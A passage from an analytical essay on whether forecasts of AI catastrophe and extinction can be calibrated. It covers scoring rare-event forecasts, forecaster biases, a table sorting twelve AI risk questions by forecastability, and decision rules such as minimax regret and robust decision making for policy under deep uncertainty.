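The sum is simple enough to redo for the logarithmic score. For a 95 per cent chance that F comes out ahead, F's expected lead has to be 1.645 times the standard deviation of the average difference between their scores. The number of questions is therefore about

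N = (1.645 × s / d)²,

where d is F's average lead per question and s is the standard deviation of the difference on one question. Call G's minimum forecast e, which here is 0.01. Averaged over all questions, F's lead is about e²/4, or 0.000025.

| What F and G answer | Average lead, d | Standard deviation, s | Questions needed, N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different questions | 0.000025 | 0.71 | About 2 billion |
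| The same questions | 0.000025 | 0.0050 | About 110,000 |
| The same questions, all about events below 1% | 0.0025 | 0.050 | About 1,100 |

The first row is higher than Narayanan and Kapoor's hundred million because they left out constant factors, which makes their version of the experiment seem even less practical. But giving both forecasters the same questions cuts that number by a factor of about 20,000, and leaving out the questions on which they agree cuts it by another factor of 100. In the last row, G's forecasts imply that 11 of the 1,100 events will happen, but only about five or six do.

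G is also only slightly too cautious, since the events G rates at 1 per cent happen about half a per cent of the time. Larger errors are easier to detect, even without a perfect forecaster for comparison. If 300 independent events each have a 1 per cent chance, the probability that none happens is 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. If each has a 1 in a million chance, that probability is 99.97 per cent. A forecaster who gives each of 300 such events a 1 per cent chance and sees none happen has therefore probably been guessing too high, since that result is about 20 times as likely if each chance is 1 in a million.

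A forecasting tournament could detect a habit of overestimating small risks, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor claim. It could collect several hundred rare events, such as coups in stable countries or failures of large banks, and have every participant forecast all of them. AI systems could answer 1,100 such questions in a day, although the organisers would still have to wait for the outcomes. The questions would also have to be unrelated. AIRO's forecasts, which are repeated weekly, would not meet this requirement, because one catastrophe or its absence would settle nearly all of a year's forecasts together.

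This makes it possible to test small probabilities in general, but not the probability of an AI catastrophe, because there aren't 300 independent AI catastrophes to forecast. To catch an overestimate this way, people would need to see the following number of independent worlds reach the deadline safely.

| Forecast | Worlds needed |
|---|---|
| 20% by 2100 (concerned group) | 14 |
| 6% by 2050 (AIRO) | 49 |
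| 2% by 2050 (LEAP experts) | 149 |
| 0.38% by 2100 (XPT superforecasters) | 787 |

We have only one world in which to test these forecasts, and a catastrophe would be much stronger evidence than its absence. If no AI catastrophe happens by 2050, the result will favour the XPT's superforecasters over its experts by only 1.04 to 1. If one happens and people survive to check the forecasts, the result will favour the experts by about 7 to 1.

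A forecaster's record on other rare events could still be useful indirectly. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that XPT participants who gave high probabilities for AI risks also tended to give high ones for biological and nuclear risks. Some of the differences in p(doom) may therefore come from a general tendency to give high or low numbers, which the 300-event test could measure. Someone whose "1 per cent" events happen once in 1,000 times should probably lower their AI estimate too. But the test would miss mistakes specific to AI, such as being wrong about whether a very capable AI would want to take power.

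AIRO's forecasts of smaller harms are more relevant to AI catastrophe. They cover cyberattacks, epidemics and incidents in which AI systems act against people's intentions, at several levels of severity and over periods as short as six months. The low levels should produce enough outcomes to score the forecasts. A good record at those levels would be some evidence that forecasts are reliable at the next level up, and the evidence would weaken with each level above that.

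### Whether precision helps at small probabilities

Another way to test small probabilities is to make them less precise and see whether the forecasts become less accurate. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) did this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* with 888,328 forecasts of world events from the Good Judgment Project. They divided the scale from 0 to 100 per cent into seven equal bands, rounded every forecast to the middle of its band and recalculated the Brier scores. Forecasts of 1 and 13 per cent both became about 7 per cent.

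In the lowest band, this made superforecasters' scores 86 per cent worse on average and 32 per cent worse on the median question, so their distinctions between small probabilities contained information. For comparison, if events happen 1 per cent of the time, forecasting 7 per cent instead of 1 per cent makes the expected Brier score 36 per cent worse.

Forecasters as a whole did much worse. Rounding their lowest forecasts worsened their scores by only 3 per cent on average, and slightly improved them on the median question. Under the logarithmic scoring rule, rounding improved scores on the median question by 7.5 per cent, mostly because it protected forecasters from the heavy penalty for being almost certain and wrong.

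In the Early Warning Project's *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It*, Friedman says that forecasters gained most from precision "when describing very small probabilities", and that they could reliably tell a 5 per cent chance from a 2 per cent chance. The published results support this for superforecasters but not for the typical participant. This difference matters for surveys of AI experts, most of whom have never had their probabilities scored.

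Critics of p(doom) often object to its false precision, and here they are partly wrong. A superforecaster who says "2 per cent" about a coup next month probably means something more useful than "very unlikely". But three things limit how far this applies to AI catastrophe:

- The forecasts covered 76 days on average, and a forecast for 2100 covers about 350 times as long.
- In the logarithmic test, Friedman and colleagues counted forecasts of 0 per cent as 1 per cent to avoid infinite penalties, so that test can't show whether anyone can tell 0.1 per cent from 1 per cent.
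- The people who gained most from precision had answered more questions, trained in probabilistic reasoning and worked in teams. Education and skill with numbers made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for accuracy.

The last result suggests that precision comes with practice, but practice works best with feedback, and forecasters get no feedback on predictions of extinction. The difference between the XPT superforecasters' 0.38 per cent and the sceptics' 0.12 per cent is well outside what this study tested.

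### Bias upwards and downwards

Since the estimates can't be checked against outcomes, it matters whether they are likely to be biased. Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons to expect them to be too high. People who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and those who fear it are more likely to join the AI safety community, where a high p(doom) can signal commitment. Forecasting also attracts people who already worry about existential risk.

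There is some evidence for this kind of selection. About 42 per cent of the XPT's experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of its superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and those who stayed may have cared more about the subject. Sarma and colleagues also warn that expert surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about how far AI will progress.

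Selection might have a large effect on survey estimates. Before a public event on AI risk in 2026, a Harvard University audience gave a median probability of about 50 per cent for extinction or severe loss of power, ten times the AI researchers' median. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the gap partly to who chose to attend. It also lists other possible causes, including a change to the question, the use of answer ranges and two years of AI progress.

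Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, less convincingly, that the logarithmic score's heavy penalty for missing a rare event pushes an unsure forecaster towards the higher end of their range. But a forecaster does best under this rule by reporting the mean of the range, which is also the calibrated answer. Suppose a forecaster thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.01 or 10 per cent. The mean is about 5 per cent, and across many such cases about that share of the events would happen. In any case, the XPT used reciprocal scoring for its extinction questions.

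Narayanan and Kapoor mention that forecasts could also be too low, but they don't discuss why, because they think people who want to restrict AI have to justify their estimates. That may be a fair rule for a political debate, but it doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low, and there are good reasons to suspect the low ones too.

Superforecasters earned their title on questions where the world mostly stayed the same. Selecting people for that record probably favours those who are slow to expect dramatic change, just as recruiting through the AI safety community favours those who are quick to expect it. This caution led superforecasters to underestimate AI's progress more than experts did. Many of the sceptics in the 2023 collaboration regarded their own forecasts as worryingly high, so a low forecast doesn't necessarily mean the forecaster is unconcerned.

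It is unclear whether better forecasters give higher or lower probabilities of AI catastrophe. In the XPT, people who were better at predicting other participants' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe, but predicting views is a different skill from predicting events. One reader of the XPT announcement noted that Samotsvety and Metaculus, which had both done very well in a recent forecasting contest, gave higher AI risk estimates than the average superforecaster. The reader acknowledged that this was a tiny sample.

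The case for upward bias is strongest for surveys of volunteers, and the case for downward bias is strongest for superforecasters. The estimates roughly fit this pattern, with experts giving higher probabilities than superforecasters. But the size of each bias is unknown, so the truth doesn't necessarily lie halfway between them. Researchers could measure part of the bias by choosing AI researchers at random and paying them enough that nearly all of them answer. This would at least distinguish the views of the field from those of its most worried or most enthusiastic members.

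## Twelve AI risk questions sorted

The table below sorts twelve AI risk questions by their form, the size of the tail, the comparable cases and the record of similar forecasts. Each gets one of four verdicts on the best forecast anyone could make today:

- A calibrated probability is within reach. Outcomes arrive often enough for forecasters to learn how wrong they usually are and adjust their ranges.
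- A probability with a known bias. Past forecasts have mostly missed in the same direction, so a reader can roughly correct for it.
- An order of magnitude at best. The true amount could be three times as large or a third as large. For a probability, the same applies to the odds, so "31 per cent" could mean anything from 13 to 57 per cent.
- No informative number. Neither past cases nor past forecasts rule out answers that differ by far more than a factor of ten.

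| Question | Form | Tail | Comparable cases | Record of such forecasts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime losses in 2028 | How-much | Fairly thin for a yearly total | Yearly FBI totals | AI forecasts not yet scored; the trend predicted 2025 well | A calibrated probability is within reach |
| Rate of a known rare misbehaviour in deployment | How-much | Thin | Over a million conversations with earlier models | Mostly within a factor of five | A calibrated probability is within reach |
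| A named benchmark's score in a year | How-much | Thin; scores stop at 100% | Earlier scores on the same test | Usually too low | A probability with a known bias |
| METR's time horizon in a year | How-much | Moderate; errors multiply | A trend since 2019 | Usually too low | A probability with a known bias |
| A major government restricting a model's release by 2030 | Yes-or-no | Not needed | One near miss | Good on short-run politics, unknown on AI policy | An order of magnitude at best |
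| Serious AI incidents reported under state law next year | How-much | Unknown | Almost none | None | An order of magnitude at best |
| An AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2035 | Yes-or-no | Not needed | Many disasters, but few clear AI ones | Almost none | An order of magnitude at best |
| An AI-enabled epidemic with over 100,000 deaths by 2030 | Yes-or-no | Not needed | Natural pandemics | None | An order of magnitude at best |
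| The year AI research is fully automated | How-much | Long; it may never happen | None | Survey dates have moved by decades | An order of magnitude at best |
| The cost of the worst AI-enabled cyberattack in ten years | How-much | Very fat | A few large attacks without AI | None | No informative number |
| An AI catastrophe by 2050 | Yes-or-no | Not needed | None | None | No informative number |
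| Extinction or permanent disempowerment this century | Yes-or-no | Not needed | None | None | No informative number |

Cybercrime ranks near the top because anyone can test a forecasting method against past losses. Reported losses grew by about 27 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024. Another year at that pace would have brought them to $21.1 billion in 2025, and the actual total was $20.9 billion. Extending the growth to 2028 gives about $42 billion, which is between the Forecasting Research Institute's median forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress.

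The worst single cyberattack is much harder to forecast than the yearly total. Suppose the costs of attacks follow a power law with tail exponent a, and λ is the expected number of attacks costing more than K in ten years. The chance that the worst one costs less than x is then

exp(−λ × (K / x)^a).

Setting this to 10 per cent and then to 90 per cent gives the two ends of an 80 per cent range. The upper end is 21.9^(1/a) times the lower end, which is a factor of 8 if a is 1.5, 22 if a is 1, and about 480 if a is 0.5. Even a forecaster who knew the exponent exactly could be left with a very wide range, and nobody knows it for AI-enabled attacks. Carpenter and colleagues note that their insurance model also needs someone to specify the distribution of losses first.

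Benchmark scores could arguably move up a class. In a one-year survey reviewed by Epoch AI, the median forecast was almost exact on FrontierMath and 20 points too low on Cybench, a cybersecurity test. Lifland and Kokotajlo report that the survey's median was 7 points too high on SWE-bench Verified. But LEAP's forecasts, which had slightly longer deadlines, were mostly too low, so it still seems wise to adjust forecasts upward somewhat.

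There is hardly any history for correcting forecasts of state incident counts, since no state has a series of yearly totals yet. The first few totals will partly reflect how companies interpret the new laws in California, New York and Illinois, which METR has described in a guide.

The year AI research becomes fully automated is uncertain partly because people disagree about how far automation has already come. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 and thought it probably could not fully automate AI research, but was not certain. Evaluators had more access for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations. Survey answers to a related question have also been unstable. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date for "full automation of labor" moved from 2164 to 2116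 between two surveys.

The panel medians for an AI catastrophe by 2050 are within a factor of eight of one another. That is not enough to justify a better class, because the panels could all be wrong together and no outcome has shown that any of them can forecast events of this size.

### The time horizon

METR's main time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. This verdict is based on the record column. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a model had nearly reached LEAP's year-end forecast for the horizon at 80 per cent success before the survey closed.

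*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a similar miss for the time horizon at 50 per cent success. In January Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60 per cent chance that it would be between about 15 and 40 hours. In February a new model reached about 12 hours. By March Cotra thought the forecast was much too low and guessed over 100 hours.

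In November, METR used a new set of harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. By that measure, Cotra's January forecast was nearly right and the corrected forecast was far too high. The tasks are different, so this isn't a fair test of either forecast, but it is a reason to correct for the bias only modestly.

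Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. Another year at that pace would turn 27 hours into about 270, while the older pace of one doubling every seven months would give about 90. The geometric midpoint is about 155 hours, but past forecasts that chose a midpoint like this were too low, so an estimate nearer 200 hours seems better. A forecaster should still allow for a slowdown, which *METR time horizons* predicted for 2026 or 2027.

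A critic would say "an order of magnitude at best" because the measurements are rough. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. The model that reached a 12-hour horizon in February had a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis.

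This is a strong objection to treating "27 hours" as a fact about what AI can do. It matters less for predicting what METR will publish, because an error that affects this year's figure and next year's equally leaves the growth between them unchanged. This reasoning doesn't hold if the tasks change. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less, so METR has to keep adding longer ones. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* therefore specifies in advance which successor to the test would count.

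Naam (2026) reports in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, for the same models, benchmark-based estimates of the horizon at 80 per cent success were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. If Naam is right, a forecaster could predict METR's figure well and still learn little about AI in an ordinary office. That would make the question less relevant but the forecast no less calibrated.

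### The major-harm event

The median expert's LEAP forecast for 2050 implies a 31 per cent chance of an AI-driven event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2035, and the median superforecaster's implies a 35 per cent chance.

Two other forecasts are hard to reconcile with these. The Metaculus page for *Will a major cyberattack, virus, worm, etc. that uses LLMs* (2023) also lists a question about damage from an AI malfunction. Manifold's market *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* has very few traders.

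| Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage (LEAP experts) | End of 2035 | 31% |
| 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage, from an AI malfunction (Metaculus) | End of 2031 | 40% |
| AI blamed for 1,000 deaths (Manifold) | End of 2035 | 73% |

The Metaculus event is more severe, has a narrower cause and must happen sooner, yet its probability is higher, at 40 per cent compared with 31. Different people made these forecasts at different times, but a consistent forecaster could not give both. The Manifold question is easier to satisfy than its death toll suggests, because a credible news report of an official finding can be enough.

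The questions also differ widely in how much damage they equate with one death. LEAP's thresholds equate a death with $2 billion in damage, Metaculus' with $200 million, and those of a market quoted in *Probability of AI-caused disaster* with $10 million. At the market's rate, LEAP's $100 billion would correspond to 10,000 deaths, not 50.

This question's placement depends on the comparable-cases column. Disasters that kill 50 people are common, but nobody knows how often AI will be the main cause. Suppose there are 20 such disasters a year. The chance of at least one AI-driven disaster in the nine years to 2035 is about 16 per cent if AI causes one in 1,000 of them, and about 83 per cent if it causes one in 100. The rule for assigning blame could easily change AI's share by that much, for example when a tired operator ignores one of an AI system's warnings and follows the next.

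This is a yes-or-no question, and the forecasts fall in the range where superforecasters do well, which is some reason to expect a calibrated probability. But hardly anyone has scored forecasts of AI harm. The Metaculus question about a major cyberattack using language models resolved "no", with forecasters at 0.4 per cent. Its deadline was the end of 2024, and a low forecast is easy when almost no time is left. A probability can still be informative, because AI is already used in vehicles, hospitals and weapons, and a forecast of one in a million would be very hard to defend.

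### The AI-enabled epidemic

This verdict also depends on comparable cases, but here even the cases without AI are scarce. If people caused none of the epidemics since 1900 that killed over 100,000, Laplace's rule gives a chance of about 3 per cent that they will cause one from 2027 to 2030. If Covid came from a laboratory, as some researchers suspect, the estimate doubles to 6 per cent.

Neither figure is about AI. If AI plays an important part in one in ten man-made epidemics and causes no extra ones, the 3 per cent becomes 0.3 per cent. If AI triples the risk and all the extra epidemics count as AI-enabled, it becomes about 6 per cent. These results differ by a factor of 20, so the estimate is slightly less precise than "an order of magnitude at best" suggests.

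Many critics would class this question as "no informative number". They could point out that the 3 per cent depends more on the length of the record than on anything known about laboratories or terrorists, and that the number of groups who will try is a guess. One could argue for the better class because researchers can study parts of the path, by testing whether AI helps people plan an attack, counting past attempts and checking how well safeguards hold. If several such studies agreed, the range could narrow before 2030.

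### Extinction and permanent disempowerment

The verdict on extinction from AI rests on the record column. The question also has no comparable case, but the gap in the record is permanent because forecasters will never get feedback, not even the partial feedback that epidemic forecasters get from smaller outbreaks.

Even if people survived disempowerment, they couldn't check in 2100 whether it was permanent. One way a collapse could count in the 2023 adversarial collaboration was if the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

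Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25 per cent chance of extinction within a few decades. The Forecasting Research Institute contrasts this with its experts' 2 per cent for a much milder catastrophe by 2050. Amodei's figure is about 200 times the sceptics' 0.12 per cent for an existential catastrophe.

A true probability of either 20 per cent or 0.1 per cent would fit the available evidence, so "no informative number" doesn't mean that the risk is low. A critic in Alexander's tradition would classify this question as "an order of magnitude at best", because many informed people give figures between 1 and 30 per cent, almost nobody gives one in a billion, and ignoring these estimates seems wasteful. That is a reasonable argument for taking the risk seriously, but the sceptics were informed too, and leaving them out to get a narrower range would assume the answer.

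### Moving a question to a better class

Shortening the horizon helps when the outcome remains uncertain. A question about whether a major government will restrict a model's release by the end of 2027 would resemble the political questions on which superforecasters have a good record. It would probably move up to the best class if the wording defined a restriction. However, it would not cover a law that first takes effect in 2029, which may matter more to a company planning a data centre.

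Forecasts of benchmark scores almost always have to be short-term. *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* points out that nobody can forecast the scores of much later AI systems on tests hard enough to challenge them, because nobody has written those tests yet.

A shorter horizon hardly helps us check forecasts of an AI catastrophe. LEAP's experts give a 0.3 per cent chance of one by 2030, so we would know the outcome soon but almost certainly learn nothing from it about whether the forecast was calibrated.

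Questions about fat-tailed harms work better when they ask about thresholds instead of an amount. Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage caused by AI* is a tiny market on the most harm an AI system will cause within any three-day period by 2027. Traders give a 64 per cent chance to the lowest band, which ends at 100 deaths or $100 million, yet the market's average is 142,000 deaths. The five lower bands can contribute at most 6,000 deaths to that average, so at least 96 per cent of it comes from the top band, to which traders give only a 5 per cent chance.

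Traders might be roughly right that the harm has a 5 per cent chance of passing 100,000 deaths, even if the average of 142,000 is meaningless. The worst cyberattack can be treated the same way by asking "Will an AI-enabled attack cost more than $10 billion by the end of 2029?", which probably belongs with the order-of-magnitude questions. But an insurer that knows the chance of passing $10 billion still doesn't know how much money to hold in reserve.

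The third option is to ask about a precursor. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should rethink their longer timelines once AI can complete multiweek software projects by itself. If two working weeks are 80 hours, METR's horizon would grow from 27 to 80 hours in about six months at the recent pace, or about eleven months at the older one. Both dates fall in 2027, which is far more precise than any forecast of when AI research will be fully automated.

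But a horizon of 80 hours on tidy software tasks might be weak evidence that a model can run a research project. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its capabilities index.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) tries to reduce this problem by working out how measurable indicators relate to the risk. Its first models cover cyberattacks, partly because cyber risk is easier to quantify. The indicators can be updated with each new AI system, but the link from indicator to harm still needs evidence. The search for cruxes in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* showed that this link is very weak for extinction.

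### Signs that a number is in too good a class

- The parts add up to something implausible. According to MIT, experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks at least a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. If those 18 were independent, the chance of at least one would be 85 per cent or more. The risks overlap, which lowers the total, but a reader needs to know by how much before relying on any of them.
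- The number is close to a line that triggers action. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* says that many risk frameworks treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, so the survey's sensitivity to its severity scale matters most there.
- A median hides a quarrel. Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation in LEAP's expert forecasts came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. One expert's range can therefore look much narrower than the panel's.
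- The deadline depends on another uncertain event. Metaculus has a question on whether an engineered pandemic will infect a billion people by five years after artificial general intelligence arrives. Its 3 per cent could be for the 2030s or the 2080s.
- Nobody can tell whether the event has happened. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra looks back at a prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. It seemed clearly wrong by the summer, but on a closer look the result was more ambiguous.
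- The forecaster's record is about something else, such as benchmark scores when the forecast is about deaths.

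## Deciding when the probability carries little information

People who disagree about the probability of a disaster can still agree on what to do about it. Here is an example with invented figures. An AI disaster would cost $10 trillion, and a government has three options:

- Do nothing.
- Delay all of the most advanced models. This costs $5 billion and cuts the risk by a tenth, for example from 2 to 1.8 per cent.
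- Monitor the models and delay one only if it shows warning signs. This trigger costs $0.5 billion, but it misses some dangers and achieves only 60 per cent of the cut.

If p is the probability of the disaster when the government does nothing, the expected costs in billions of dollars are

- doing nothing: 10,000p
- trigger: 0.5 + 9,400p
- delay: 5 + 9,000p.

The trigger has a lower expected loss than doing nothing when 600p exceeds 0.5 (p above about 0.08%), and delay has a lower expected loss than the trigger when 400p exceeds 4.5 (p above about 1.1%). These break-even probabilities divide the scale into three bands, each with a different best option.

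| Probability of the disaster | Best option |
|---|---|
| Below about 0.08% | Do nothing |
| About 0.08% to 1.1% | Trigger |
| Above about 1.1% | Delay |

The government only needs to know which range the probability falls in. Delay is best at both 2 and 20 per cent, so advisers who disagree between those figures don't need to settle the matter. They would need to settle a disagreement between 0.7 and 2 per cent, because the best choice changes between those two figures. These are roughly the probabilities that the XPT's superforecasters and LEAP's experts, respectively, gave for an AI catastrophe by 2050.

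The same figures show how much a better forecast is worth. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.01 per cent or 3 per cent. Delay has the lowest expected cost, but if p is 0.01 per cent, delay costs $4.9 billion more than doing nothing. Learning the true value before deciding has a 50 per cent chance of saving that amount, so it is worth up to $2.45 billion. If p is equally likely to be 3 per cent or 10 per cent, learning the true value is worth nothing, because the government would delay either way.

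The bands also support Alexander's case for stating a number instead of a word. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 per cent. They would use that label only for a figure about a thousand times lower. They see such different interpretations of the same number as a reason to give up on numbers. But 15 per cent is in the band for delay and 0.015 per cent is in the band for doing nothing, and a reader told only that someone was an "optimist" would not know which applied.

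The probability is only one of the inputs. For a measure compared with doing nothing, the break-even probability is

cost / (loss × share of the risk removed).

If delay removed a hundredth of the risk instead of a tenth, both boundaries in the table would be ten times as high. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on what developers and governments do. That is right, so a government also has to forecast how much its measure would change the risk, and it may know even less about that than about p.

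### Rules for choosing without an agreed probability

Sometimes the parties can't even agree on a range of probabilities. Researchers call it deep uncertainty when people can't agree on the probabilities or on the model that would produce them, and they have proposed several rules for making decisions under it.

The oldest is worst-case choice, which Abraham Wald developed in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950). If L(a, s) is the loss from option a when the world turns out to be in state s, the rule is:

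choose a to minimise max over s of L(a, s).

In the example, this favours doing nothing, a result that people who appeal to the worst case rarely intend. None of the options rules out the disaster, so in the worst case it happens anyway and the government loses $10 trillion plus whatever it spent.

They usually have in mind an option that removes the danger completely. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and argues that slowing down isn't enough and the driver has to stop. Under Wald's rule, a ban that cost $9 trillion and removed the risk would be better than doing nothing, even if the risk were one in a billion.

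But there is more than one worst case to avoid. Amodei opposes stopping partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. If that outcome is included, stopping no longer avoids every disaster, and the choice depends on which is worse. Nobody can list everything that might go wrong, and people leave out alien invasions because they think them too unlikely. The rule of avoiding the worst case therefore still requires a judgement of probability when someone decides which outcomes to include.

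### Minimax regret

Leonard Savage proposed a less gloomy rule in *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). Regret is the difference between what an option costs and what the best option would have cost in the same state, and the rule is:

choose a to minimise max over s of [L(a, s) − min over b of L(b, s)].

Suppose the government considers four values of p and treats each as a state. The table gives the regret in billions of dollars.

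| Option | p = 0.01% | p = 0.5% | p = 3% | p = 10% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 2.5 | 25 | 95 | 95 |
| Trigger | 0.4 | 0 | 7.5 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| Delay | 4.9 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 | 4.9 |

Delay has the smallest maximum regret because at worst it wastes the $5 billion it costs, while the other options can be far more expensive mistakes.

If a more sceptical official allows only probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 1 per cent, the largest regrets become 5.5 for doing nothing, 0.4 for the trigger and 4.9 for delay. The rule then favours the trigger, although nothing about AI has changed. With 0.01 per cent as the lowest value, the answer switches from the trigger to delay once the highest value passes about 2.4 per cent. A disagreement over whether to include 3 per cent is therefore still a disagreement about the probability.

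The rule can also change the government's choice when an option is added that the government then rejects. Suppose the list is 0.01, 0.5 and 2 per cent, for which the rule favours the trigger. Now add a much stricter measure that costs $15 billion and cuts the risk by a fifth. The largest regrets become 14.8 for the strict measure, 13.5 for the trigger and 10 for delay, so the rule rejects the strict measure but switches from the trigger to delay. A lobbyist could exploit this by suggesting measures that nobody will adopt.

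### Ranges of probability

A person can also keep the probability but state it as a range, then rule out any option that isn't best somewhere in that range. If the range is 0.2 to 1 per cent, only the trigger remains. If it is 0.01 to 12 per cent, all three options remain, and choosing among them requires something more than the range.

Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler supplied a way to choose in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). If C is the set of probability distributions that a person considers possible, the rule is:

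choose a to minimise max over P in C of the expected loss from a under P.

Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that a person whose preferences meet certain conditions, including a dislike of unknown odds, behaves as if judging each option by its expected utility under the least favorable probabilities in a set. Wald's rule instead judges each option by its worst possible outcome. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule is much more sensible here because an option gets credit for making a disaster less likely, even if it can't rule one out.

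In the example, every option's expected cost rises with p, so the worst probability is always the top of the range, and the bottom has no effect on the choice. A government with a range of 0.01 to 10 per cent would act as if the risk were 10 per cent and choose delay. With a range of 0.01 to 1 per cent, it would choose the trigger.

Relying on the top of the range is awkward for AI, because the top is the least reliable part. One alarmed adviser can raise it, and the others can't lower it by giving lower estimates. A common compromise puts a weight α on the top of the range and 1 − α on the bottom. For a range of 0.01 to 10 per cent, delay is best if α is above about 0.11. But choosing α here amounts to choosing a single probability within the range.

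### Robust decision making

Robust decision making is closer to how engineers test a bridge. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), a report for RAND. They define a robust strategy as one that does reasonably well, compared with the alternatives, across a wide range of plausible futures. Analysts look for one in four steps:

1. Simulate each option in many futures, often thousands.
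2. Find the conditions under which a promising option does badly.
3. Change the option so that it copes better with those conditions.
4. Repeat, then show the people deciding which trade-offs remain.

One simple version of the test counts the futures in which an option's regret stays below some tolerance t:

choose a to maximise the number of futures s with regret(a, s) ≤ t.

The worked case needs only 12 futures, which combine four values of p (0.01, 0.5, 3 and 10 per cent) with three values for how much delay cuts the risk (1, 10 and 20 per cent). In each future, the trigger still achieves 60 per cent of that cut.

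| Option | Futures with regret up to $1 billion | Futures with regret up to $5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4 | 6 |
| Trigger | 8 | 8 |
| Delay | 6 | 12 |

The trigger looks most robust with a tolerance of $1 billion, but delay looks most robust with a tolerance of $5 billion. The count also weights all 12 futures equally, which is close to assuming they are equally likely. Adding ten more futures with tiny risks would make delay look worse.

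The count is the least useful part of the method. The search for weak points is more useful because it shows that the trigger does badly only when the risk is at least 3 per cent and delay would cut it by at least a tenth. A government could therefore start with the trigger and commit to a general delay if evidence for both conditions appeared.

It could also ask how likely those conditions would have to be before it should delay now. If the futures within each group are equally likely, the break-even probability is about 8 per cent. People who can't agree on p(doom) may find it easier to say whether this specific set of conditions is more or less than 8 per cent likely.

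None of these rules helps with disasters nobody has thought of, which worry Carpenter and colleagues most. A strategy that is robust in a thousand futures may fail in one the analysts didn't imagine.

### Pascal's wager and infinite losses

Some people think extinction is so bad that its probability hardly matters. The loss is in the denominator of the break-even formula, so the break-even probability approaches zero as the loss grows without limit. Blaise Pascal used the same reasoning in the seventeenth century to argue that it is rational to believe in God, since even a tiny chance of infinite happiness outweighs any finite sacrifice.

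Narayanan and Kapoor think the same reasoning is why some people are convinced that AI should be society's top priority. If extinction has an unfathomably large negative value because it prevents the birth of everyone who might have lived later, then preventing it always comes first.

Infinite values don't support any particular policy. Alan Hájek pointed out in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (2003) that someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to believe in God also has an infinite expected reward, because half of infinity is infinity. If preventing extinction had infinite value, a ten-year pause and a leaflet about AI safety would have equal expected value as long as each had some chance of preventing it.

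A measure might also make extinction more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting AI development would probably do so. In the worked case, suppose delay has a 60 per cent chance of cutting the risk by a tenth and a 40 per cent chance of raising it by a tenth, because a careless rival gets ahead. The average cut is then 2 per cent, so the probability at which delay beats doing nothing rises from 0.5 to 2.5 per cent. If the average cut were negative, delay would be harmful at any probability, and higher stakes would make it more harmful.

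Most forecasts give AI catastrophe more than a tiny probability, so it is unfair to call all worry about AI a Pascal's wager. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that even a 1 per cent risk to billions of lives would justify drastic measures, so they want much better evidence before governments rely on such a figure.

### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman found a similar problem without assuming an infinite loss. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) asks how much people should give up today to have a little more in a future that may go very badly.

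An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have less. In a standard model, its value is C^(−η), where C is future consumption as a share of today's and η sets how fast the value rises as people get poorer. With η = 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much if consumption halves and 10,000 times as much if it falls to a hundredth of today's level.

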